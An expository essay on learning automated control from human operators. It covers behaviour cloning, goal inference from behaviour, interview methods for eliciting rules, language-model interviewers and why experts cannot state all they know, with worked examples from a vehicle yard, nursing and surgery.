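Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that cloning need not be much worse than interactive correction. Their proof looks at whole runs instead of single steps. A run controlled by the clone develops just as it would under the operator until the clone first departs from what she would do. The share of runs with a departure is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, and the operator's traces are enough to keep it low. They show that this share shrinks in proportion to the number of recorded runs and does not grow with their length. A departure adds at most *T* to the loss, so the expected loss grows with *T* rather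 than *T*².

The result depends on several conditions:

- The training method must minimise the logarithmic loss, which penalises the program more heavily the lower the probability it gave to the operator's actual action. This is already common practice.
- The operator's way of acting must be one that the program is able to represent.
- The program must use the same rule throughout the run, or at least rules that share most of their content, and not a separate one for each step.
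- The operator must always act the same way in the same situation. If her actions vary, the number of recorded runs needed can again grow with *T*², and in the worst case interactive correction doesn't help.

In experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the clone's loss did not grow with the length of the run. But the demonstrator was a neural network with the same design as the clone, so the clone was guaranteed to be able to represent its way of acting, and nobody can guarantee this for a crane driver. In another task, closing brackets in the right order, longer sequences required a more complex network, and the loss increased with length. Foster and colleagues expect interaction to help in practice, to an extent that depends on the problem.

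Continuous actions, such as setting the angle of a steering wheel, can make a clone's errors worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that these errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even if the machine is stable. Demonstrations that cover the possible situations well prevent this growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends having the clone commit to several actions at a time and collecting exploratory demonstrations. Adding turbulence to a flight simulator, as Arentz did, is one way to get them.

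### The same actions fit many goals

A system given the operator's goals could work out what to do in a new situation. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer those goals from the operator's behaviour. A reward function gives every action in every situation a score, and the method looks for one that makes the operator's recorded actions the best available or close to it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot reveal the reward function. They describe a person by two unknowns, her reward function *R* and her planner *p*, which covers everything that leads from her goals to her actions, including biases and errors of reasoning. Traces of her behaviour show only the combined result, *p*(*R*). For any reward function, some planner would turn it into exactly the actions she takes.

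For the yard operator, this allows all of the following descriptions:

- She wants to prevent accidents and acts sensibly.
- She wants to cause accidents and always picks the action that serves this worst.
- She has no goal and follows a fixed habit.
- Her only goal at each moment is to do the very thing she does.

All four predict the same actions in all eight situations, not just the four recorded ones. So recording her for longer would not help, even if the log covered everything that can happen in the yard.

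A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing the sign of both the sensible operator's goals and her planning turns a program for her into one for the perverse operator. This takes very little code, so the two descriptions are about equally simple.

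The description with no goal is among the simplest possible, because it only needs to state what she does. A sensible description must also specify which mistakes she tends to make and how strongly, so it is probably longer. If so, a preference for simplicity would favour the description with no goal. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step from the variety of human biases, but they don't claim to have proved it.

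If all these descriptions predict the same actions, a system that only copies the operator can use any of them. But a system that can do things she couldn't, or should do better than she did, needs to know which one is true. For example, a pilot who always lands too fast may be in a hurry or may have a bad habit. The traces are the same either way, but a system that pursues her goals should keep the speed if she is in a hurry and correct it if it is a bad habit.

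Nobody believes that the yard operator is trying to do damage and failing at it. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and they conclude that people must share assumptions about one another that go beyond a preference for simple explanations. Engineers have to build such assumptions into the program because it can't derive them from the traces.

The most common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose each action with probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. If slowing is worth 2 and running normally is worth 1, the operator slows with probability *e*² / (*e*² + *e*) = 0.73. This allows for occasional slips but not for systematic mistakes. If a nurse puts off an unpleasant task every day, a program that assumes this will infer that she doesn't value the task. Some researchers therefore model particular biases, such as giving too much weight to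 the near future.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that these methods can perform well on well-defined problems. But the inferred goals can be no better than the method's assumption about human error. Asking the operator which of her actions were mistakes can help, although people's judgements about their own values may change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

### Emergencies that never reach the log

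Recordings of skilled work contain few emergencies because skilled operators avoid them. Camacho and Brazdil (2001), in *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones*, used recordings of 90 left turns that one of them flew in a simulated F-16. The log had about 481,000 entries, one every tenth of a second, or more than 13 hours of flying. The aircraft never left its safety limits, which included staying within 100 feet of the intended altitude and 3 degrees of the intended bank angle, so the log contained no example of how to get back inside them.

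Even ordinary corrections were rare. Entries in which the pilot left a control alone outnumbered those in which the pilot changed it by 36 to 1, so a program that never touched the control would match the pilot 97 per cent of the time. To avoid producing such a program, Camacho and Brazdil trained one decision tree to decide whether to act, using equal numbers of both kinds of entry, and another to decide how large a change to make. The resulting clone completed all 90 turns. Rebalancing the data works for rare events, but it can't supply events that the log lacks. If a type of emergency occurs once in 10,000 hours on average, a log of 1,000 hours has only about a one in ten chance of containing it.

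A more skilled demonstrator can provide even fewer examples of how to recover from mistakes. In another experiment by Ross and colleagues, a planning program that could calculate the exact consequences of its actions demonstrated how to play Super Mario Bros. It always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. An ordinary clone often got stuck against an obstacle because no demonstration showed how to get free, and further demonstrations didn't help. With DAgger, when the clone got stuck during training, the planning program supplied the right action for that position. Later clones learned to free themselves. The best version covered about 3,000 of the 4,200 to 4,300 units in an average stage.

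Getting stuck in a video game does no harm, but de Haan and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a partly trained program gets into. Emergencies can be simulated instead, but a simulation covers only what its designers included.

Another remedy is to pretrain the model on large collections of text, pictures or video before training it on the operator's traces. Those collections include many accidents that have never happened in this yard, so the model may stop for a fallen ladder even if no trace includes one. It is much less likely to have learned that a vehicle braking on this yard's ramp will lose its load.

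### How far current robots generalise

Experiments with robots directly test how much this background knowledge helps. Many robots now use vision-language-action models, which turn camera pictures and a written instruction into movements. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) compared pretrained models of this kind with programs that learned from scratch, all trained on the same 500 demonstrations, and the pretrained models generally did better. But the comparison took place in the same light box as the demonstrations, so it shows how well the robots learned the tasks, not how they would perform elsewhere.

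*GlanceWAM* (2026) reports results on a real robot. Its model had learned from internet video, and its only robot data were 50 demonstrations of each task. The researchers ran each task 50 times from randomised starting conditions, and the model's average success rate was 79.2 per cent. The average was 69.6 per cent for π0.5, a well-known model that had also trained on large amounts of robot data, and 48.0 per cent for Fast-WAM. GlanceWAM succeeded in 94 per cent of the trials that involved stacking cups with one arm.

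The robot learned a lot from 50 demonstrations, without needing to see every starting position. But these were the same tasks it had been shown, and about one attempt in five failed. That failure rate may be acceptable for stacking cups, but it would not be for driving a vehicle around people.

For situations that differ more from the demonstrations, *APT* (2026) describes 110 trials in which a robot had to pick up a named object and put it in a named container. The researchers made the task harder in stages, starting with familiar objects and then introducing new objects, containers and surroundings. Both APT and π0.5 did well with familiar objects, but APT did better at every stage, especially when the instructions were unfamiliar. Two models that look competent on the demonstrated task can therefore differ in new situations.

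*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) tests two such models, π0.5 and the smaller SmolVLA, in simulated scenes with several objects, and measures grasping separately from choosing the right object. It concludes that the grasping is robust but the connection between the instruction and the object is brittle. In these models, at least, learning how to carry out an action transfers to new scenes better than learning which object the action is for.

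## How operators are interviewed and their answers made into rules

The yard operator is still at work, so an engineer can ask her whether she slows down when it is windy and nobody is near. Her answer settles that case, but the engineer had to know to ask about wind and people, and a longer list of attributes would have too many combinations to ask about. Interviewers therefore need ways to get operators to bring up what matters, and a procedure for turning imprecise answers into conditions that a program can check.

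### Five ways to question an operator

Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow (1999) observed that most engineers relied on a small set of techniques that had changed little since the late 1980s. They named thinking aloud, repertory grids and laddering. The table also includes the open interview and the Critical Decision Method.

| Method | What the interviewer does | What the operator produces | What kind of rule results |
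|---|---|---|---|
| Open interview | Asks broad questions about the job | General statements and stories | Broad rules, often without thresholds or exceptions |
| Thinking aloud | Records the operator talking as she works | A running commentary | Rules that link a cue to the next action |
| Critical Decision Method | Takes her back through a difficult incident | A timeline of cues, judgements and choices | Rules for recognising and handling rare situations |
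| Repertory grid | Asks how two of three cases are alike and unlike the third | New attributes, and a rating of every case on each | Rules that a program computes from the ratings |
| Laddering | Keeps asking "why?" and "how?" | A hierarchy of goals and means | Rules grouped under the goal they serve |

An open interview is the easiest kind to arrange. In *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs*, Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues (2026) began by asking specialists at Siemens to describe how they typically draw a chart of simulation data. Answers to such a question cover typical situations, but a system that takes over the work also has to handle unusual ones, so the interviewers also gave the specialists example tasks to talk through.

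An operator who thinks aloud describes her decisions as she makes them. A crane driver might say "it's drifting left, so I'll wait" while she holds the controls still. A log that records only control movements, like the one from the flight simulator, would not show that decision. Afterwards, engineers match each remark in the transcript with what she did next. But the commentary covers only what happens during the session, so it misses the same rare situations as the log. Some operators can't think aloud at all. A tutor, for example, can't talk to a researcher and a child at once.

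### Going back over a difficult incident

The Critical Decision Method, which Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor described in 1989, uses operators' memories to study situations that rarely occur. The operator recalls a difficult incident and draws up a timeline of it with the interviewer. They then go back through the timeline, and at each turning point the interviewer asks what she noticed, what she thought was going on and what else she could have done. The interviewer can also change a detail of the incident and ask what she would have done then.

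Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used the method with neonatal intensive care nurses. The study was about necrotising enterocolitis, a disease in which part of a baby's bowel becomes infected and dies. Nurses need to catch it early, but the first signs are subtle and can look like those of an immature digestive system.

Nineteen nurses from three hospitals each gave an interview lasting an hour and a half to two hours. Fourteen were highly experienced, averaging ten years in neonatal intensive care, and the other five averaged two. Each nurse first described a case in which she had rightly suspected the disease. The interviewer then asked for a case in which her suspicion had been wrong, and one in which she had missed the early signs or suspected something else. Asking about errors was sensible, because successes alone would not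 show which signs are misleading.

The researchers divided the incidents wherever a nurse's assessment changed, which gave 117 segments. For each segment they noted the cues, how concerned the nurse was, whether she suspected the disease and what she did. Two people independently coded 24 of the segments. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored about 0.81 for both the cues and the level of concern, 0.74 for whether the nurse suspected the disease, and only 0.50 for her actions. The low agreement on actions makes it harder to turn the interviews into rules, because every rule needs an action.

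Counting how often nurses mentioned a cue doesn't produce a rule either. A swelling belly came up in 9 of the 20 segments at the second level of concern, but in only 5 of the 26 at the fourth. By then, the nurses probably had worse signs to talk about. Militello instead sorted the cues into three groups. The early bowel signs include a swelling belly, vomiting and traces of blood in the stool. The signs of infection include changes in colour or activity and more frequent pauses in breathing. The late bowel signs include a hard or discoloured abdomen and visible blood in the stool. The interviews then yielded three rules:

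- If one or two early bowel signs appear, start to suspect the disease and look for more bowel signs and for infection.
- If two or more early bowel signs appear together with signs of infection, in most cases tell a doctor or the nurse in charge, so that they can consider stopping feeds.
- If any late bowel sign appears, call a doctor immediately.

The interviews added something useful, because the nursing textbooks that Militello consulted often listed the signs without separating early from late. A nurse could follow these rules, but a program would soon get stuck. A baby with three early bowel signs and no infection matches none of them, since the first rule covers at most two signs and the second requires infection. The words "in most cases" allow exceptions that nobody has listed. One of the signs of infection is "look of the baby", which no monitor records.

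The rules also leave out the experienced nurses' practice of searching a baby's chart for another explanation of an out-of-range reading before treating it as a sign of disease. Militello wanted to find out whether the method could extract such knowledge, and she reports no trial of the rules on other babies. She found few differences between the two groups of nurses, perhaps because even the less experienced ones had worked for at least two years.

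Researchers still use the method in nursing. *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method* (2026) describes interviews about how nurses recognise sepsis, which supplied realistic training scenarios. The method can also show whether a system will fit into the work. Staff may reject a system that ignores how they work, so Baxter, in *Using cognitive task analysis to facilitate the integration of decision support systems*, applied the method in a neonatal unit during the development of FLORENCE, an expert system for ventilator settings.

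### Comparing cases and asking why

A repertory grid is useful when the log lacks an attribute that nobody has thought of. At the courier firm whose log left out loose dogs, an interviewer picks three addresses from a courier's round and asks her how two of them are alike and different from the third. "At the first two there's usually a dog loose," she says, "and at the third there isn't." The interviewer turns this into a scale from 1 (never a dog) to 5 (always a dog), and the courier rates every address on her round. Comparing another three addresses might reveal another attribute, such as steep steps.

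The result is a table with a row for each address and a column for each attribute, which is the form a decision-tree program needs. The courier supplied the attributes without being asked for a rule, and a program can work out from her past deliveries which of them affect what she does. The method can miss an attribute that is the same for all the chosen addresses.

In laddering, the interviewer starts from one statement and moves up or down from it. Suppose the babysitter says she rings the parents when the child's temperature is high. The interviewer asks why, and she says they can decide whether to call a doctor. The interviewer asks why that matters, and she says a sick child may need treatment quickly. To move down, the interviewer asks how she can tell that the child is getting worse, and she says he stops drinking and is hard to wake.

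The "why" answers help when the usual action is impossible. If the parents don't answer the phone, a system that has only the rule "ring the parents" will keep ringing, while one that also has the goal can call a doctor itself. The "how" answers replace a vague word with something observable. An interviewer could have asked Militello's nurses the same question to find out what the "look of the baby" consists of.

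Corbridge, Rugg and colleagues write in *Laddering* that laddering grew out of the repertory grid and produces a hierarchy of concepts. They report three experiments with the technique, one on metal corrosion.

### From an answer to a rule

Even a detailed answer usually isn't a rule yet. In *Uncovering the tacit*, a study of obstetric nurses, one nurse describes a patient who had given birth three days earlier. The patient's blood pressure had risen slightly to 140/90, she kept rubbing her temples, her vision was blurry, and she had a history of high blood pressure in pregnancy. The nurse suspected the high blood pressure had returned.

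This answer describes a single case, like a row in a log, except that the nurse has picked out the attributes she considers relevant. A rule that required all of them would miss a patient who had every other sign but wasn't rubbing her temples. To find out which attributes the rule should require, the interviewer has to take away one at a time and ask whether the nurse would still have been suspicious.

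An invented exchange with the yard operator shows the remaining steps. The interviewer asks what she does when it is windy and nobody is near. She says, "In a strong wind I slow down, because the load starts to swing."

First, the interviewer has to name the attribute. The log has a yes/no column for wind, but the operator says she means gusts, not a steady breeze. The yard's gauge records the strongest gust, so the interviewer uses that. The operator also mentions a load, which the log leaves out, so the interviewer adds a column for whether the vehicle is loaded.

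The interviewer next needs a threshold for "strong". The operator can't give a number, because she judges the wind by how the load moves. So the interviewer looks up the gauge readings for loaded trips that the operator remembers well. She drove normally when gusts reached 30 and 35 km/h, and slowed down at 45 and 50. At 40, she says, it would depend. The threshold therefore lies between 35 and 45. If slowing is safe, the interviewer can choose 35 and accept a few unnecessarily slow trips.

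The interviewer then asks when she would not slow down in such a wind. She says she would keep her speed on the level crossing, because you shouldn't linger there.

The interviewer then reads the rule back: if gusts exceed 35 km/h and the vehicle is loaded, slow down, unless it is on the level crossing. The operator objects that she would never drive onto the crossing with a load in that wind. She only meant that she would keep going if a gust caught her halfway across. A system following the rule as first written would have taken a swinging load over the crossing at normal speed. Burge's *Knowledge Elicitation Tool Classification* lists this kind of step as a separate method, called teachback.

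Finally, the interviewer checks the rule against the four recorded cases. In case 3 the operator slowed, but the delivery notes show that the vehicle was empty, so the rule doesn't explain what she did. She has a simple answer: there were people about, and she always slows for people. The interviewer now has four rules:

- If gusts exceed 35 km/h and the vehicle is loaded, slow down.
- If people are near, slow down.
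- If gusts exceed 35 km/h and the vehicle is loaded, do not drive onto the level crossing.
- If the vehicle is already on the crossing, keep to normal speed until it is clear.

When it is windy and nobody is near, the vehicle now slows if it is loaded and runs normally if it is empty. The operator explained that the fourth rule overrides the first, but nobody has asked her whether it also overrides the second when someone is standing near the crossing. The rules also don't yet define "near" as a specific distance.

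A language model can help find attributes before the interview. In *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (Kovalerchuk and Fegley, 2025), a model suggests factors the expert might not think to mention, and the expert then reviews the list. As with pretraining, the list is likely to miss the peculiarities of a particular yard.

### What the methods yield

*The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques* (Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1990) compared four methods in two fields, with eight experts in each field. The methods were a structured interview, thinking aloud, a form of laddering, and a card sort, in which the expert sorts cards into piles and explains what the cards in each pile share. Thinking aloud was commonly used but proved the least efficient. Both fields involved classification, which means deciding what kind of thing something is. Driving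 a crane is a different sort of task, and a running commentary on the movements may be more useful there.

Schweickert, Burton and colleagues, in *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques*, questioned experts on lighting for industrial inspection. They used a structured interview, a card sort and a version of "twenty questions", in which the engineer infers rules from the information an expert asks for. The interview and the twenty questions produced about the same number of rules, and the card sort produced fewer. More rules are not necessarily better, since some may be wrong or trivial.

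In this experiment, two engineers separately extracted rules from the same transcripts, and their rules did not fully agree. They agreed slightly more on rules from the interview than on rules from the twenty questions. A system's rules therefore depend partly on who reads the transcript, which is a good reason to read each rule back to the operator.

Other experiments tested automated or combined methods. Rugg, Corbridge and colleagues, in *A comparison of sorting techniques in knowledge acquisition*, found no significant difference between the types of knowledge experts gave when sorting by hand and on a computer. Sherlock and Rugg (2003), in *Using laddering and on-line self-report to elicit design rationale for software*, asked people about the design of web pages. They concluded that laddering and self-report together brought out points that either alone would probably have missed. The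 designers also rarely referred explicitly to the guidelines in the academic literature, so an engineer who relied on those guidelines would have written different rules.

### Rules from two experts in a working agent

The Siemens project put rules from interviews into an agent, built on a language model, that writes code to draw charts of engineering simulations. Ulan uulu and colleagues interviewed two specialists, one in the simulation software and one in chart design, for 60 to 90 minutes each. To justify interviewing so few, they cite *Eliciting knowledge from experts* (Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1995) for the view that one to three experts are enough to build a coherent knowledge base. Coherence is easier with few experts because fewer people can disagree, but coherent rules can still be wrong.

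The specialists stated many of their rules outright. The simulation specialist said that a study isn't finished until its objectives have converged, meaning that further runs no longer change the best values much. The engineers wrote rules of this kind as short programs that check the data and produce a report for the language model. The chart specialist wanted at most two variables on a chart of a simulation's history, with solid lines for variables that had converged and dashed lines for the rest. The engineers put this guidance into the model's standing instructions.

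The specialist put the design guidance into words, and the part about dashed lines can be stated as a simple rule, "if a variable has not converged, draw it with a dashed line". Ulan uulu and colleagues call the guidance tacit and say that it couldn't be reduced to simple rules, which is hard to accept for the dashed lines.

They also collected more rules after a first version of the agent produced uninformative charts. This is a good way to find gaps, since people often find it easier to notice what is wrong with a bad chart than to list everything a good one needs.

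Twelve people scored the charts from five tasks on a scale from 0 to 3. The tasks involved car batteries, an electric motor and a suspension part. The agent averaged 2.60. A comparison system, which had the language model and a library of manuals and code examples but not the experts' rules, averaged 0.85. The difference was largest for the electric motor. The comparison system scored 0.42 because it drew 14 variables on one chart, with an axis so long that the lines looked flat. The agent drew two variables and scored 3.00.

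This suggests that two interviews can help a great deal when the general model lacks some basic conventions of the job. But Ulan uulu and colleagues don't report hiding from the evaluators which system made each chart. The agent also had extra parts, such as a program that sorted the requests, so the experts' rules may not account for the whole difference. On one task, the agent's chart was clearer than the comparison system's but less insightful than the human expert's. On another, the agent failed to pick out the unusual design the user wanted to see, because it had no part that detected outliers.

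### Language models in the interview

People conducted the Siemens interviews, but human interviewers are expensive. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) notes that interviewers must listen and think of the next question at the same time, which can be stressful. A language model doesn't tire and can interview many operators at once.

In *Investigating Knowledge Elicitation Automation with Large Language Models*, Van den Bent, Pernisch and Schlobach (2025) interviewed two human experts about the game Dungeons & Dragons, and also interviewed ChatGPT in the role of an expert. People and ChatGPT then each turned the answers into an ontology, a structured list of the concepts in a field and how they relate. An ontology contains no rules for action, but it supplies the attributes that such rules would use.

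The interviews with ChatGPT were better organised and quicker, taking about 10 minutes rather than 35, according to an unsigned summary of the study. ChatGPT's ontologies left out a lot of the information, more than the ontologies that people built. The summary also says that 19 to 32 per cent of the concepts in ChatGPT's ontologies appeared nowhere in the interviews. If a model added conditions to an operator's rules at that rate, she would have to check every one.

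Van den Bent and colleagues recommend that a model replace the expert and that a person build the ontology. This could work for a game with published rulebooks, but not for a yard without any. A journal rejected their paper, and the reviewers' objections included the small number of experts and the single subject. One reviewer suggested testing the model as the interviewer instead.

*LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025) tested a chatbot that interviews customers to find out what they need from a software project, a job usually done by an analyst. Across 33 simulated interviews, the chatbot made errors at about the same rate as trained human interviewers when it had carefully refined instructions. It captured roughly 70 per cent of the intended requirements. If an operator's rules were equally hard to get, about three in ten would be missing, and the transcript would not show which ones.

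*From Tacit Knowledge to Structured Documents* (Roudiere and Lento, 2026) describes a system tested with employees of a French consulting firm. The system uses three programs that run on the same language model. One asks the questions, and another writes up the answers. The third scores the draft from 0 to 5 on each item the document must cover, then sends the first program the next topic to ask about. A section is complete when every item scores at least 4.

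Twelve employees used the program to report on their projects. Each session involved about 30 questions, and sessions took 94 minutes on average, compared with four to five hours for writing a report by hand. The finished reports averaged 6.84 out of 10, compared with 6.47 for handwritten reports that a senior employee had rated as high quality. However, the language model that wrote the program's reports also graded both sets, so the scores may partly reflect a bias toward its own style.

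The employees' behavior during the sessions is more informative. The program tended to repeat similar questions when an item's score stayed too low, and seven of the twelve employees locked the section about their own tasks to make the program move on. The scoring helps ensure that answers are complete, but it doesn't distinguish between an operator who has left something out and one who has nothing more to say. An operator who can't lock the section might invent an exception just to end the questioning, and the system would then store it as a rule.

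Satisfaction and engagement ratings have a similar weakness, since they don't measure how much usable knowledge an interview produces. Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues (2026), in *Modular AI-Powered Interviewer with Dynamic Question Generation and Expertise Profiling*, built an interviewer that adjusts its questions to how much the participant seems to know. Participants gave it average ratings of 4.45 for satisfaction and 4.33 for engagement. A pleasant interview may still help by keeping operators talking for longer.

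In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025), a language model questioned employees, also played by language models, to find out what the columns of a company's data table meant. It recovered everything in 94.9 per cent of 864 simulations, partly by following up when one employee named another who might know more. It could succeed without speaking to the one specialist who knew the whole table. This is useful in a large firm, where the first problem is often finding the right person. But the simulated employees held their knowledge as separate facts that they could state when asked, and much of what a skilled operator knows is harder to separate and put into words.

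## Why operators cannot state all they know

The yard operator knew a lot about gusts, loads and the level crossing, but she mentioned it only when the interviewer asked. Even a patient interviewer will miss some knowledge. Practice may have made a skill automatic, so the operator no longer notices what she does. She may think something is too obvious to mention, or a colleague may know part of what the work requires. She may sincerely give a reason that did not influence what she did, or she may know the answer and withhold it. A transcript rarely shows which of these has happened, and each needs a different remedy.

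### Skill that practice has made automatic

Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. Physics gives a formula for how sharply a tilting bicycle has to turn at a given speed to stay up, but cyclists keep their balance without knowing it, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off.

In the early 1980s, the psychologist John Anderson described how a skill can become hard to state. A learner driver starts with instructions, such as "press the clutch, move the lever, release the clutch", and recalls each one as she acts. With practice, steps that always follow each other merge into a single rule that links the situation directly to the action. The driver then changes gear faster and has more attention for the road, but she no longer needs the instructions and may struggle to recite them.

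If the operator was taught the steps and has forgotten them, an engineer can look for them in a training manual or ask somebody who learned the job recently. This won't help if the operator learned by trial and error, because there may never have been any instructions.

### Two students write down their skill

Bratko, in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, describes an experiment on skill acquired in this second way. Eight students learned to control a simulated cart with a pole balanced on it. They didn't know it was a cart. They saw only four bars labelled A, B, C and D, which showed the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of rotation. They could only push left or right, always with the same force.

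The cart started 2 metres from the centre of its track. To succeed, a student had to bring it to the centre and keep it there for two seconds. A trial failed if the cart left the track, the pole tilted more than 45 degrees or 15 seconds passed on the simulator's clock. The simulator ran at an eighth of normal speed to make the task easier. Each student had 150 trials.

The researchers then asked two students who had succeeded at least once to write their strategy as a program that calculated the push from the current values of A, B, C and D. The students examined their own thinking, tried out their ideas on the simulator and wrote many versions, typically about 30 lines long, but none completed the task. Their final version, written after about a week, could bring the cart to the centre, but the pole fell when the program tried to slow the cart down.

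Control theory solves the task with a weighted sum of the four values, and the sign of the sum determines which way to push. This rule fits in one line of code, so its length doesn't explain why the students failed.

The students gave two explanations. Some of their decisions were reflexes, which they were probably unaware of. They had also paid attention to how long a bar had been moving in the same direction, which their program couldn't take into account because it received only the current values. The students could say that they had used this, so it wasn't tacit knowledge. An engineer could have solved the problem by letting the program store earlier readings.

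One of the two students, Andrej Zalar, later ran a rule-induction program on recordings of his own control. It produced several working controllers, most of them much shorter than the programs he had written by hand. But he might also have written a better program under the conditions in which he made the recordings. By then he knew what he was controlling, could see an animated picture of it, and drove with special care to give a clean demonstration.

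The controllers also behaved unlike Zalar. He usually kept pushing in one direction for five to eight time steps, while the controller that Bratko examined changed direction about five times as often. It could do the task, but an engineer reading it would have learned little about how Zalar did it.

Bratko got closer by replacing each numerical attribute with its sign (negative, zero or positive) and adding the direction of the previous push. From the same recordings, a decision-tree program then found a strategy that one could explain to a beginner. An operator who is pushing left keeps pushing left if the pole is rotating left. If the pole leans left but is coming up, the operator keeps pushing left until it is upright or nearly so. The rules for pushing right are the mirror image.

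This makes the pole rock back and forth, but it doesn't specify exactly when to change direction. The operator can steer by changing direction a little earlier on one side, which makes the cart drift sideways. Bratko set these turning points partly from the recordings and partly by experiment. The finished controller moved very much as Zalar had, and it still worked when Bratko changed the starting position or the properties of the cart and pole.

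### Instructions that fail as programs

Bratko based his choice of attributes on what crane operators had said in an earlier study with Tanja Urbančič. The two researchers asked the operators to describe their skill so that a novice or a program could use it. None of the descriptions worked as a program. One operator said to change the force "a little before the next minimum" of a swinging value and then to wait until it was steady. A program can't act on "a little before", and it can't work out from the current reading alone when the next minimum will come.

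The same words are useful to someone preparing data for rule induction. The operator left out the exact rule but named the attributes from which a program might learn it: whether a value is rising or falling, whether it has just turned, and how far it swung last time. None of these appears in a table of current positions and speeds.

Vague instructions can also help another person. *Learning and understanding human skill* (Urbančič, 2001) reports an experiment in which six volunteers each had 200 trials on a crane simulator, again without knowing what it simulated. They then compared strategies and had 50 more trials. Two improved significantly. One cut his best time from 75.64 to 56.84 seconds and credited a single number he hadn't known before. A volunteer who had no consistent strategy became confused when she tried to mix in somebody else's. Nobody had the 50 extra trials without the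 discussion, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

People can use incomplete advice because they fill in the rest by practising. A program can do the same if it has somewhere safe to practise. Urbančič reports that rough knowledge of how a system behaves can shorten a program's learning by trial and error. A vehicle in a working yard cannot practise safely, so it needs more precise advice than "a little before".

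### How much experts leave out

Trainee surgeons depend on what experienced surgeons tell them, so researchers have measured how much the experts leave out. People often repeat a figure of about 70 per cent. Neurosurgical Atlas' *Surgical Decision-Making* makes a much stronger claim than these studies support, that experts may be consciously aware of only about 30 per cent of the decisions they make during a procedure.

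Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, interviewed ten trauma surgeons about inserting a shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past a damaged artery. Four described the procedure from memory, and five described it using instruments and visual aids. The tenth went through a cognitive task analysis, in which an interviewer asks systematically about steps and decisions. Surgeons who worked without this help omitted nearly 70 per cent of the necessary decision steps. This figure covers only the decisions in one procedure, as described by at most nine people. It also measures what the surgeons failed to mention, and they may have been aware of most of the steps they left out.

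How researchers count a step also matters. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three surgeons with reputations as outstanding teachers while they taught a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The researchers told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. An interviewer later went through the film with each surgeon and asked about every decision. From these interviews the researchers listed 26 steps and, separately, the decisions, then checked how much of each list the surgeons had mentioned while teaching.

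| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps explained | Decisions mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Sullivan and colleagues give the number of decisions as 14 in some places and 16 in others. The printed list has 16, which fits the figure of 25 per cent, since a quarter of 14 would be three and a half decisions. Only one person did the interviews and analysis, so nobody checked whether someone else would have divided the procedure the same way.

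The lists give equal weight to very different things. Positioning the patient is one step, and so is getting the camera round a sharp bend in the bowel. A surgeon might not mention the patient's position because the trainee can see it. But one of the decisions is how hard to push without causing harm, which a surgeon may know only by feel.

Every item on these lists came from the surgeons' own interviews, so at least one of the three must have been able to state it when questioned. Anything that none of them could put into words could not be counted as an omission. The percentages therefore measure how much questioning adds to an unprompted account, not how much surgeons know but cannot state.

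*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) shows the effect of prompting directly. It covers three surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening in the throat that lets a patient breathe. They left out 73 per cent of the decisions, an average of 3.6 from a list of only five. In interviews, the surgeons described 44 per cent of the full list of 46 items without prompting and 66 per cent with it. They could therefore state about a fifth of the list but did so only when prompted.

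The omitted items can be worth collecting. In *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) questioned six surgeons about the same throat operation and combined their answers into one reference list. They randomly assigned 26 trainees to a course based on that list or to the usual course. On a model of a patient, the trainees from the new course scored 17.75 out of 19, and the others scored 15.14. Five surgeons scored the trainees without knowing which course each had taken. However, the scoring checklist came from the same interviews as the new course, and one of the interviewed surgeons taught that course, so it had an advantage in this test.

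### What seems obvious and what colleagues know

A surgeon who tells a trainee what to do but not how may assume the trainee already knows. Sullivan and colleagues point out that trainees are often reluctant to ask. An autonomous system has even less background knowledge than a trainee. A babysitter who explains when to ring the parents is unlikely to add that the system mustn't leave the child alone in the bath while it rings them. She could state this rule immediately if she thought of it. Operators may think of such rules when an outsider asks naive questions or, as in the Siemens project, when a first version of the system makes an obvious mistake.

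The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), calls knowledge of this sort relational, the first of his three classes. People could state relational knowledge, but they keep it secret, assume everyone has it or don't realise somebody needs it. Somatic knowledge depends on the body, like a cyclist's balance. Collective knowledge belongs to a community, and a person acquires it by taking part. For example, a driver who moves to another city has to learn how closely drivers there follow each other and when they expect to be let in. The traffic code doesn't settle this, and local habits may change.

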